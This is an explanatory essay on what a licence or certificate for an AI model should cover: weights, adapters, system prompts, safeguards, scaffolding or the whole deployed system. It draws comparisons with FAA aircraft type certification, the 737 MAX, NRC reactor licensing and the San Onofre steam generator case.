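# What counts as the certified artifact when licensing an AI model

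## What could an approval of an AI model attach to?

An approval is the permission a company needs from a regulator to build, use or sell a product. Licences and certificates are both approvals. Every approval names a particular thing, the certified artifact, and covers only that. An aircraft type certificate names a design, and a reactor licence names a particular plant. With artificial intelligence (AI), the choice is less obvious. What people call "a model" is usually a set of files inside a larger product, and the company that runs the product can change almost everything around those files without changing the files themselves.

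Most current AI laws require companies to disclose information or carry out an assessment rather than obtain a licence, so for now the question mostly concerns laws that do not exist yet. The European Union's AI Act goes further for the systems it classes as high-risk. Kuch and Kirmes's *AI Certification*, an overview from Germany's national accreditation body, describes two routes under the Act. Either the company declares that its system conforms, or an independent assessor, called a "notified body", examines it. Where the Act requires the outside assessor, the product may carry the EU's CE mark only after it passes.

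### Why the object matters

Certification in other industries already uses a fixed vocabulary. Under the international standards that Kuch and Kirmes summarise, an assessor shows that an "object of conformity assessment" meets specified requirements, using methods that depend on the type of object. The assessor audits an organisation's management, but inspects and tests a dataset. For an AI model, the assessor also validates the maker's claims, in addition to inspection and testing. Kuch and Kirmes list certification with continuing surveillance only for the complete AI system, although a certification scheme can draw on assessments of the system's parts.

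The same dependence appears in AI testing. Many current products put a model inside a scaffold, software that lets the model work in steps and use tools. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends that evaluators judging the model run it in several scaffolds and report how far the conclusions shift. Evaluators judging the deployed product can treat its one scaffold as part of what they are testing. The study measured how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models on the same tasks. It found a reliability of 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, but only 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks. The low figure is imprecise (the interval runs from almost zero to 0.58), but it still makes a ranking from a single scaffold poor evidence about the models themselves.

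What the approval covers also determines which changes require a new review. If a regulator approves only the model's files, the company can rewrite the product's instructions without one, but if the regulator approves the whole product, adding a tool might require a new application. The choice affects who holds the approval, since one company often trains the model and another builds the product. It also affects how an inspector checks that the version in use is the one that was approved. For a set of files, the inspector could compare digital fingerprints. For a whole product, the inspector would need a long list of versions and settings, and a way to see which of them are in use.

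### The parts of an AI product

Suppose a developer trains a large language model, Larch, and three products are built on its weights. Larch Chat is a chat assistant on the developer's website. Larch Code is a coding agent that can use a browser and run commands on a computer through a shell. Larch Claims belongs to an insurance company, which trained Larch further on its own correspondence and uses it to answer policyholders.

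Everything an approval could attach to is built around the weights, the numbers set during training. The developer stores them in files and usually doesn't change them after release. The architecture specifies which operations to perform with those numbers, in what order, and how the operations connect. The weights and architecture together make up the AI model, and both are needed to produce an answer.

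Fine-tuning is further training for a narrower purpose. It can alter all the weights, but a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes less computing power by leaving the original weights frozen and training a small add-on called an adapter. Where the original model multiplies its input by a large matrix W, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B and A are two much smaller matrices that contain all the changes. If the insurer used LoRA, its copy of the original Larch files would match the developer's exactly, but Larch Claims would still behave differently from Larch.

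An approval could also attach to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer places before every user's input. A deployer can change this text in minutes, but it matters for safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company's large language models of September 2026, reports that the safety instructions in the system prompt of its claude.ai website improved the handling of harmful requests in single exchanges and in longer conversations.

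Sampling settings control how the product picks words from the model's output. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score z_i. The software turns these scores into probabilities with the formula p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T), where T is the "temperature". At a low temperature, the software almost always picks the token with the highest score, and raising the temperature gives other tokens a greater chance.

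Filters check what goes into the model and what comes out. Some follow written rules, while others are classifiers, smaller trained models that sort text into allowed and forbidden. Filters, monitoring and limits on access are all safeguards, which a company adds around a model to prevent harmful use or behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards. The general public can use Fable, which blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of those blocks in Mythos, which is available to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company kept this arrangement in November.

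The safeguards can affect test results. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, highlighted Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks on which Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which its earlier, less precise cybersecurity safeguards had intervened. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its cause matters more here because it lies outside the weights.

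A filter can even add a second model to the product. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which announced the earlier version in June, said that another model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some topics. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A user of Fable 5 was therefore dealing with two sets of weights and a switch between them.

Many products also search a database and add the results to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Larch Claims might look up the customer's policy this way. The insurer could then change the answers by editing a document, without changing the model.

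Scaffolding (some engineers say "harness") controls much of what an agent does. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), it determines what text the model sees, how to interpret the model's output, which tool calls to carry out, when to retry after an error, how to compress a long history and when to stop. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. Authors define the scaffold differently. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, counts every fixed part except the weights, including the system prompt. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the harness by its function, as the system that enables a model to act as an agent, and adds that a test of "an agent" tests the harness and model together. A regulator who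 wrote "scaffold" into a licence would have to specify which definition applied.

Tools are programs that the model can call, such as Larch Code's shell and browser, and permissions limit what the model may do with them. Memory is the notes that the product keeps from one step or session to the next. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes a certificate for agents that records the model's provider, name and version, plus a hash of the list of tools. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from digital content, and almost any change to the content changes the hash. While the agent runs, software recomputes the hash and grants access only if it matches the one in the certificate. Adding a tool therefore cuts off access, but adding a memory does not. One weakness is that when a tool's code is secret, the hash covers only the tool's public description, so the tool's owner could change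 the code without changing the hash.

The last item in the inventory is the serving software, which loads the weights onto processors, passes requests to them and returns the results. In May 2026 the G7 countries issued guidance on a "software bill of materials" for AI, a parts list in a standard format (G7, 2026). The Italian and German cybersecurity agencies led the work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* describes seven groups of entries. The system-level entries include all software dependencies and frameworks and an account of how the components interact. According to SecurityWeek, the recommended entries for each model include its name, version, producer and hash value. The G7 wrote the guidance for supply-chain security, but a licensing authority would need much the same list.

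### Where the model ends and the system begins

Everyday usage leaves unclear which of these parts belong to "the model", and official usage is little better. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun et al., 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and technical documents, and found many more definitions of "AI system" than of "AI model". Most of the official definitions derive from texts of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which changed its own description of a model. In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of the system's environment, but by 2024 it described a core component that makes inferences from inputs to outputs. The EU AI Act uses "AI model" to define "general-purpose AI model" but does not define "AI model" itself. *The definition of 'Artificial Intelligence' in SB 1047* (2024) found that the drafters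 of a Californian bill on models had borrowed a definition written for systems.

Sun and colleagues propose definitions of "AI model" and "AI system" for today's neural networks. An AI model is "trained parameters and their architecture", with architecture meaning only the exact computation needed to run those parameters. An AI system consists of one or more models, an interface that receives inputs from an environment and returns outputs to it, and the configuration that connects these with any other components.

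To decide where a part belongs, they began with three properties they drew from the OECD's 2024 text: the part is a core component that the system needs for inference, its parameters change during training, and they usually stay fixed after deployment. They then reduced these to a simpler test, under which a part belongs to the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. Architecture does not consist of trained parameters, but they include it because parameters alone cannot compute anything. The table gives their verdicts. The entries for architecture and agent parts come from their discussion.

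| Element | Component of the system? | Trained parameters? | Part of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture | Yes | No | Yes, because the weights cannot run without it |
| Adapter from fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt | No, an input | No | No |
| Temperature | No, a setting | No | No |
| Filter that follows written rules | Yes | No | No |
| Filter with a trained classifier | Yes | Yes | In some cases |
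| Retrieval database | Yes, if built into the system | No | No |
| Memory stores and tool-use code | Yes | No | No |

Some entries are open to question. Sun and colleagues class the system prompt as an input in their tables, but in the text they allow that a stored prompt can be a component of the system. Either way, the prompt is not part of the model, since it has no parameters. They also leave open whether the tools available to an agent belong to the system, which would matter a good deal to anyone licensing Larch Code.

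Filters are hard to classify. A trained classifier is a component and consists of trained parameters, so it meets both conditions. But under a further rule in the paper, several trained parts form one model only if they produce a single inference together and cannot be used for that purpose on their own. Adapters meet this rule, as do the sub-networks of a "mixture of experts", an architecture that sends each piece of input to a few of many specialised parts. A filter that reads a message and returns "allowed" or "forbidden" works on its own, so it is a second model inside the same system. Elsewhere, the paper places output filters and guardrails at the level of the system, which fits the rest of its scheme better. On that reading, an approval of "the AI model" would leave out every filter.

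Developers have moved towards describing the whole system rather than the model alone. Researchers introduced model cards in 2018 and 2019 as short documents that, according to *Knowledge Cards* (2026), set out a model's intended use, its performance across groups and its known limitations. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) explains that this came to seem too narrow because a company that builds a model into its own product needs to know the model's risks in that setting, which a card about the model alone cannot supply. The paper credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises at the boundary of the system, from data through model to product.

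Developers have since moved from "model cards" to "system cards", but unevenly. Sun and colleagues trace how OpenAI went from a model card for GPT-3 in 2020 to a system card for GPT-4 in 2023, and how Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7 in 2025. Google DeepMind kept the title "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although the document covers safety filtering in the product. The newer label doesn't guarantee precision either. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic notes for each evaluation whether it tested Fable 5.1, which matches what the public gets, or Mythos 5.1, which reflects the underlying capabilities. But it describes Mythos as having more permissive safeguards in one passage and none in another. A licence would have to resolve that inconsistency, even if readers of a system card can tolerate it.

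### Three candidates

An approval could attach to the weights, together with the architecture needed to run them. The developer of Larch would hold the approval, which would cover those weights in both Larch Chat and Larch Code, whatever instructions and tools are used with them. It would not cover the insurer's adapter, because the adapter consists of trained parameters that the regulator never saw.

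Alternatively, the regulator could approve the weights together with the system prompt and safeguards. Larch Chat and Larch Code would then need separate approvals if their prompts or filters differed, and so would Fable and Mythos, even though they share the same weights. The approval would still not cover the shell or the browser. Whether it covered Larch Claims would depend largely on whether requests still passed through the developer's filters or the insurer had replaced them with its own.

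The widest candidate is the deployed system, which includes the model and its system prompt, safeguards, scaffolding, tools, permissions and serving software. Each of the three Larch products would be a separate certified artifact. The approval of Larch Code would extend to what the agent may do in the shell and on the web. The insurer would be the natural holder of the approval for Larch Claims because it assembled that product.

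Some authors would regulate something other than the model. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) consider general-purpose AI a poor regulatory target because people can repurpose a single model. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would focus mainly on the large developers at the frontier, with a smaller role for rules about particular models or uses. Kuch and Kirmes give a technical reason to look at the company: assessors lack agreed methods for judging complex neural networks directly, so certifying the firm's management system is for now "the only trust anchor available". A company licence would still need conditions, and even a simple one such as "test before release" would leave unclear whether Larch's developer must test the weights, the chat assistant or the agent with a shell.

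## What does an aircraft type certificate cover?

An aircraft type certificate approves a design, so a manufacturer that holds one can build hundreds of aircraft without proving the design safe again each time. The US government issued its first type certificate in 1927, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) now runs the system under *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Cole Salvador's proposal for approving AI, discussed later under the case for approving weights, is modeled on this system.

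### The design and its limits

The certificate is based on the type design, a set of documents that defines the product. It contains the drawings and specifications, a list of them, and information on the dimensions, materials and processes that determine structural strength. It also contains the airworthiness limitations, which are compulsory maintenance limits, such as the number of flights after which an operator must replace a part, and any other data needed to judge later aircraft of the same type by comparison. The British version of the rule, the UK CAA's *21.A.31 Type design*, also lists the methods of manufacture and assembly that make each aircraft match the design.

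Besides the type design, the certificate includes the operating limitations, a data sheet that summarises the approved type, the regulations with which the FAA recorded compliance, and any other conditions. The operating limitations matter most here. A design that is safe at one weight or speed may be dangerous at a higher one, so the FAA approves it only for use within stated limits.

To get the certificate, the manufacturer submits the type design with test reports and calculations. The FAA normally applies the rules in force on the day of the application. If those rules have no suitable standard for a novel feature, the agency writes special conditions for that product. Much of the evidence comes from flying. For most aircraft, the reliability flights must total at least 150 hours, or 300 if the aircraft has a new type of turbine engine.

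Flight tests use a real aircraft, which might differ from the drawings. The manufacturer must show that the test aircraft matches the type design, and may not change the aircraft between that check and the FAA's test. AI evaluators face the same problem when a developer keeps training a model or adjusting its filters during testing.

### From a design to a single aircraft

A factory can build a good design badly, so the FAA uses a production certificate to approve a manufacturer's quality system for making particular products. That system has to control design data, suppliers, manufacturing processes and inspections, and keep parts that don't match the approved design off the aircraft.

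Each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which the FAA issues if the aircraft conforms to the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. Conformity doesn't establish that the design is safe, which the FAA decided earlier, or that the aircraft is still in safe condition, since it may have worn out after leaving the factory.

In practice, the FAA relies on its approval of the factory to avoid examining every new aircraft closely. If the maker has a production certificate, the owner is entitled to an airworthiness certificate without further proof, although the FAA may still inspect the aircraft. If the maker has only the type certificate, it must provide a statement of conformity and the FAA must inspect the aircraft.

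The eCFR text also sets different transfer rules for each certificate. A company can sell or license a type certificate, but it can't transfer a production certificate, which depends on the company's own organisation and quality system. An airworthiness certificate passes to the buyer with the aircraft and generally stays in force only while maintenance and alterations follow the rules.

For Larch, the language model in the earlier example, a type certificate would cover the design of the model or product. A production certificate would cover the developer's process for releasing and installing it, and an airworthiness certificate would cover a single running installation.

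### Engines and parts

US law treats engines and propellers as products with their own type certificates, so an engine maker can obtain approval for a design that several aircraft manufacturers will use. The certificate allows the maker to seek approval to install the engine on certificated aircraft, but the aircraft must still meet its own requirements with the engine installed.

Under rules known as ETOPS, the FAA approves certain aircraft for routes far from a suitable airport. For twin-engine aircraft, the approval covers a particular combination of airframe and engine. For combinations approved to fly up to 180 minutes from an airport, the certificate holders must issue guidance to airlines that keeps in-flight engine shutdowns to one per 50,000 engine-hours across the world fleet. Manufacturers who use a faster route to ETOPS approval must also track problems through at least the first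 250,000 engine-hours of service.

Individual parts and appliances can also be approved. A Technical Standard Order (TSO) is a minimum performance standard for a type of part or appliance, and a company that meets it can receive an authorization covering both design and production. The FAA's *Technical Standard Orders (TSO)* explains that this authorization does not allow anyone to install the item. The applicant has shown only that the item meets a standard independent of any particular aircraft, and installation requires a separate approval. By contrast, a parts manufacturer approval, which companies use to sell replacement parts, requires the design to meet the rules for the product the part will go into.

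Approving Larch's weights alone would resemble a TSO authorization. It could establish that the model met some minimum standard, but whether Larch Code should have access to a shell would be a separate question, like whether an approved part may be installed in a particular aircraft.

### Software on board

Software is part of the aircraft's design, but it has no dimensions or materials to put on a drawing. Manufacturers usually follow DO-178C, a standard from the American aviation body RTCA that the FAA accepts as a way to show compliance. It grades software from level A, where a failure would be most serious and the required work is most demanding, to level E. For each approved version, the manufacturer keeps a configuration index that identifies the source code, the program that runs on the aircraft and the tools used to build it. The software gets a part number, so a mechanic can check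 what is loaded on an aircraft's computer.

DO-178C also allows "user-modifiable" software, which an airline can change within agreed limits without asking the regulator to review each change. For example, an airline might change the format of routine messages to its ground staff. The manufacturer must show in advance that such changes can't interfere with the rest of the software. If software provides this protection, its developers must build it to the same level as the software it protects.

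A regulator could copy this idea and let a deployer edit part of a system prompt without a new approval, but it would be difficult to show that the editable part doesn't affect the rest. In an aircraft computer, engineers can confine the airline's settings to their own area of memory. A language model uses the same weights to process the editable text and its safety instructions, so an edit meant to change the tone of its replies could also change what it refuses.

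### When the design changes

Aircraft designs stay in production for decades, and manufacturers keep changing them. The regulations classify these changes by how much they affect the aircraft.

| Change | Test | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | No appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or other characteristics that affect airworthiness | Use an approval method that the FAA accepts, which may come before it sends in any data |
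| Major, by the certificate holder | Any larger change that doesn't need a new certificate | Provide data, show compliance, and amend the certificate or get a supplemental one |
| Major, by another company | The same | Get a supplemental type certificate |
| New type | A change in design, power, thrust or weight so extensive that it needs a substantially complete investigation | Apply for a new type certificate |

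A supplemental type certificate consists of the FAA's approval of the change together with the original type certificate. This lets a specialist firm modify another company's aircraft without recertifying the whole aircraft. Similarly, the insurance company that added an adapter to Larch could supply evidence about the adapter and rely on the developer's approval for the rest, provided that the evidence about the original model still held with the adapter in place.

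The changed-product rule, section 21.101, determines which safety standards a changed aircraft must meet. By default, the change and the areas it affects must meet the standards in force when the company applies for the change. But the company may use older standards if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, that it doesn't affect a particular area, or that meeting the newer standard would add little safety or be impractical. A change is automatically significant if it abandons the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The FAA must also consider earlier design changes, which makes it harder for a company to produce a very different aircraft through a series of small changes.

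### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967. In March 2017 it approved the 737 MAX 8 by amending the original certificate, so Boeing could use older standards for some parts of the aircraft. Two MAX 8s crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which affected its handling at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. At first, MCAS was for high speeds only. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser at most about 0.6 degrees.

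In 2016, Boeing concluded from flight tests that it needed MCAS at low speeds too. According to the US House transportation committee's final report of 2020, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also dropped the g-force condition, so a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor could set MCAS off. MCAS could then act repeatedly, even after the pilots had corrected for it.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard assessments as MCAS changed, and that the documents it submitted did not evaluate MCAS as a complete, integrated function. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that engineers in Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but had not simulated a failed sensor. The test pilots therefore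 never faced the several alarms that such a failure sets off, and that the pilots in both accidents faced.

The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the 2016 redesign. The FAA's flight-test staff had known about it, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training told the inspector general they had not.

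A wider certificate would not have solved this problem, because MCAS was already part of the type design. The FAA approved the whole aircraft but relied on analysis that partly described an earlier version of it. The rule against altering a test aircraft offers little protection here, since the analysis can go out of date even if nobody alters the aircraft during testing. The joint review recommended that regulators revise the changed-product rules so that every change is evaluated for its effect on the whole aircraft. An AI regulator that approved a complete agent would need a similar rule, because a developer could give the agent more authority one permission at a time.

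In November 2020, the FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in the United States. It issued an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition, that required new flight-control software with a specific part number. Operators had to verify that both flight-control computers had the approved version. The new MCAS compares readings from two sensors and acts only once per high angle-of-attack event.

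### Aircraft that contain machine learning

MCAS followed rules that engineers had written, but European regulators are now working out what to approve when an aircraft contains a trained model. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) makes the AI-based system the object of assessment. The applicant needs evidence that the system performs its intended function safely within a "declared operational domain", meaning the conditions in which people will use it. The evidence includes data management, robustness testing, configuration control and a link to the aircraft's safety assessment. EASA also considers a machine-learning model's behaviour inseparable from the data and learning process that produced it, so the assessment covers training too.

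The system contains a smaller unit, the "AI/ML constituent", which includes the model and has its own operational design domain. For a camera system that helps pilots find the runway, the system's operational domain might be daytime approaches to paved runways, while the constituent's design domain would specify properties such as distance, viewing angle and image brightness. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, notes that EASA makes these definitions central but gives developers no further guidance on writing them. The paper proposes a standard table format for both domains.

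EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, an earlier concept paper, has separate steps for the trained model, the "inference model" and the system that contains it. The inference model is the version that runs on the aircraft's own hardware. To produce it, engineers may have to compress the trained model or store its numbers less precisely, and tests of the original don't show whether the conversion changed its behaviour. In that paper, EASA also assumed that training had ended and that the model would stay frozen after approval.

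These ideas are still being turned into binding rules. EASA published its first formal proposal in November 2025. The proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or works with them (Level 2), and EASA planned a second one for 2026 to fit the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). In June, EASA (2026) opened a further concept paper for comment, which extends the guidance to Level 3, where the human user may be absent during the operation. Early uses are likely to be narrow. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first to be alerts that an aircraft may overrun the runway, followed by the detection of other air traffic.

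EASA takes a different approach to AI tools that organisations use in their own work. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's outputs, the tool may not need qualification. If people rely on the outputs in a safety-related activity without that check, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. The same model could therefore need qualification in one workplace and not in another.

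### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Aviation regulators approve a design separately from the aircraft built to it, and this approach suits AI well. Showing that a copy matches the approved design is easier for model weights than for aircraft. Aircraft built to the same drawings differ slightly and then wear, so each one needs inspection and maintenance. A copy of Larch's weights can match the original bit for bit and will still match after years of use. Approving a design together with its operating limits also carries over, but the limits can be harder to check for AI, because no instrument measures whether a user asks a chemistry question with harmless intent in the way that one shows a pilot the airspeed.

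An application for a large airliner's type certificate stays valid for five years, and the manufacturer can ask for an extension. Anthropic, by comparison, announced three versions of Claude Fable between June and November 2026. A regulator that treated each version as a new type would have to work far faster than the FAA does. If it treated them as amendments, it would need a way to decide how much of the earlier evidence still applied.

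That decision is harder for AI because a model's design is less useful for predicting its behaviour than an aircraft's. An engineer can use a wing's dimensions and materials to calculate the load at which it should break, and then test the prediction. The weights and architecture of Larch specify its calculations just as completely, but nobody can work out from them which requests it will refuse. EASA acknowledges a milder form of this problem even in single-purpose aviation systems, whose behaviour engineers may not be able to describe fully by breaking requirements into smaller ones, as they do for conventional software.

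The FAA's category of minor changes depends on being able to predict a change's effects. An engineer can usually say in advance that a new seat bracket will have no appreciable effect on how an aircraft flies. A developer who has trained Larch for one more day can't tell whether its behaviour has changed appreciably without testing it again. Comparing the old and new files would show how much each number changed, but not whether the new model had become more likely to help someone build a weapon.

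## What does a nuclear reactor licence cover?

In the United States, every nuclear power reactor has its own licence, even when two reactors of the same design stand side by side. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which issues the licences, can also certify a reactor design, much as the FAA approves an aircraft design. Certification alone doesn't entitle anyone to build or run a reactor. The licence also covers a site, a company with its staff and procedures, and limits on how the company runs the plant. It therefore resembles an approval of a whole deployed system, and its history gives some idea of what such an approval would cost.

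### A certified design and a licensed plant

Under Part 52 of its regulations, the NRC certifies a standard design by adopting it as a regulation. Westinghouse's AP1000, a pressurised-water reactor, is Appendix D to Part 52. A company that wants to build an AP1000 can refer to the appendix instead of proving the design safe again, but it still needs a combined licence to build and operate a particular plant. Most older US reactors received a construction permit and then a separate operating licence under Part 50.

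Units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, both AP1000 reactors, illustrate how site, design and licence approvals are combined. The NRC issued the site permit in August 2009 and approved the reactor design through rulemaking. As it explained in its decision on the plant licences, it held separate proceedings on the site permit and the licences. It issued the combined licences in February 2012 (Roberts, *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation*).

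A design certification doesn't establish whether a company is competent to run a reactor, whether the ground at its site is suitable, or whether the builders followed the drawings. To check construction, the NRC gave each Vogtle licence a list of inspections, tests and analyses, with criteria for passing them. According to the NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (2024), its staff verified 398 completed items for Unit 3 and 364 for Unit 4. The agency cleared Unit 3 to operate in August 2022 and Unit 4 almost a year later.

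Reactors of the same design can also have different licence terms. Before Unit 3's first chain reaction, its operator found leaks and vibration in some pipes. The licence required the operator to cool the plant down for the repairs, because its limits assumed a reactor core that had already run at full power. A new core is much less hazardous, so the NRC granted urgent amendments that allowed the repairs without the cooldown. The operator then applied for separate start-up limits for Unit 4.

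### What the licence fixes

A nuclear licence is based on a set of documents called the licensing basis. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) gives the legal definition as the NRC requirements that apply to a specific plant and the operator's written commitments for meeting them. The licensing basis includes every change to those commitments over the life of the licence.

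The main document is the final safety analysis report. It describes the plant's equipment, what the equipment has to do, and the analyses meant to show that it will work in an accident. It also describes procedures, so if an accident analysis assumes that control-room staff will close a valve within ten minutes, the description includes both the action and the time.

The company uses this analysis to derive a shorter set of limits, the technical specifications, which the NRC approves and attaches to the licence. In an example from the NRC, the safety analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, so a technical specification sets the same maximum. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications* requires five kinds of entry for an operating reactor.

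| Category | What it fixes |
|---|---|
| Safety limits and related settings | Bounds on important variables, to protect the barriers that hold in radioactive material, and the settings of automatic protective devices |
| Limiting conditions for operation | The lowest level of working equipment and performance at which the plant can run safely |
| Surveillance requirements | Tests, calibrations and inspections that confirm the plant is still within its limits |
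| Design features | Materials and layouts that would significantly affect safety if someone altered them, and that the rows above don't cover |
| Administrative controls | Organisation, management, procedures, record-keeping, review and reporting |

If the plant exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut the reactor down and may not restart it until the NRC agrees. If the plant fails to meet a limiting condition, the operator must shut the reactor down or follow a remedy the specifications allow, such as repairing a pump within a set time.

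The licence also covers how the company operates. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), a reactor licence requires the company to carry out a quality assurance programme. Another condition sets the minimum number of qualified control-room staff on each shift. A company can therefore breach its licence by understaffing a shift, even if the reactor's equipment is sound.

A company can never change the technical specifications on its own, so the more they include, the less it can change without the NRC's approval. Some licences from before 1969 designated no technical specifications. For those plants, the regulations treat the entire safety analysis report as technical specifications, so in principle even a small correction to the report would need approval. Modern licences fix a small number of limits and leave the rest of the description open to controlled change. A licence for Larch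 Claims could likewise fix which customer records the model can read and when a person must review its answer, and leave the description of the model, the filters and the insurer's procedures to a longer safety report.

### Changes an operator may make alone

Operators replace equipment and rewrite procedures throughout a reactor's life. Section 50.59 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Changes, tests, and experiments*, dates from 1962 and determines which of these changes need permission. It defines a change as anything the operator modifies, adds or removes that affects what equipment is designed to do, how it does it or how staff control it. Altering an evaluation that shows the equipment will work also counts as a change.

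Under industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed, the operator should establish that a change is safe before applying section 50.59, which determines only whether the NRC must approve the change in advance. Replacing a part with an identical one is maintenance and falls outside the section. For other changes, the operator does a short screening to see whether a full evaluation is needed. The inspector general found that operators did about 475 screenings and about five full evaluations per reactor each year.

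In a full evaluation, the operator answers eight questions in writing. Would the change:

1. make an accident that the safety report analyses more than minimally more frequent?
2. make a malfunction of equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely?
3. make the consequences of an analysed accident more than minimally worse?
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse?
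5. create the possibility of a type of accident that the report doesn't analyse?
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a result that the report doesn't analyse?
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material?
8. depart from a method of evaluation that the report uses to establish the design or analyse its safety?

If any answer is yes, the operator must obtain a licence amendment before making the change. Any change to the technical specifications also needs an amendment, regardless of the answers. The last question covers the evidence behind the licence, because an operator could otherwise switch to a more generous calculation that makes a weaker plant look as safe as before. The operator may alter part of a method if the results stay essentially the same or become more cautious, but it may adopt a different method only if the NRC has approved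 that method for the intended application.

The words "more than minimally" date from a revision of the rule by the NRC (1999), which gave operators more freedom to make changes that have little effect on safety. The agency's staff count an increase in the consequences of an accident as minimal if it uses up no more than 10% of the gap between the current calculated value and the regulatory limit. If the safety report calculates a radiation dose of 5 rem from some accident and the limit is 25 rem, the gap is 20 rem, so a change may add up to 2 rem. If it adds the full 2 rem, the next change starts from 7 rem and may add up to 1.8 rem. After n changes of the largest permitted size, the remaining gap is 20 × 0.9ⁿ rem, so ten of them would raise the dose to about 18 rem without a licence amendment.

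The NRC's plan for reviewing safety reports includes a guideline value that acts as a second ceiling and can stop the increases sooner. Even so, the agency's advisory committee objected in a published letter that the staff had not adequately justified choosing 10%, although the industry also accepted that figure.

When a change needs an amendment, the operator applies under section 50.90. The NRC publishes a notice, members of the public can ask for a hearing, and the staff write up their reasons for approving or refusing the application. For changes made without NRC approval, the operator keeps its written evaluation and sends the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. The NRC also inspects a sample of these decisions.

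### The San Onofre steam generators

The best-known dispute over section 50.59 concerns San Onofre, a California plant whose last two reactors, Units 2 and 3, each had two steam generators. In a steam generator, hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils a separate supply of water to make steam for the turbines. The tube walls keep the reactor's radioactive water out of the steam.

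The original steam generators were wearing out, and in 2004 Mitsubishi Heavy Industries won the contract to make replacements. Each replacement had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, used a different alloy for the tubes, and weighed about 24 tons more. In 2006, the operator, Southern California Edison, told the NRC that it would replace the generators under section 50.59. This was the usual route, which 53 of the 65 US plants with steam generators had taken since 1989. Only six replacements had followed a licence amendment.

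Edison did the screening and the full evaluation, and concluded that the new steam generators themselves needed no licence amendment. *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015) notes that amendments were needed to the technical specifications on inspecting and repairing tubes and on the pressure inside the reactor building after an accident. NRC inspectors looked at the evaluation for Unit 2 in 2009, as one of 35 items in a routine sample, and raised no objection.

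On January 31, 2012, about a year after Unit 3 received its new steam generators, one of their tubes leaked. Edison shut the reactor down and estimated that the leak could have given a member of the public 0.00005 millirem of radiation, against an annual limit of 100. But more than 100 tubes in Unit 3 had worn from rubbing against each other, and eight of them failed pressure tests. Unit 2, which used the same replacement design, had only two tubes with this kind of wear.

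The cause was a design error. Conditions around the tubes were more severe than Mitsubishi had calculated, and the flow made the tubes vibrate until they hit one another. The NRC (2013) found that Edison's staff had repeatedly questioned the computer model behind the calculation but eventually accepted the design.

Edison wanted to restart Unit 2 at no more than 70% power. NRC staff asked how this would satisfy a technical specification that required sound tubes at full licensed power, and Edison applied for an amendment to lower the limit. Edison closed both reactors permanently in June 2013, before the NRC had decided.

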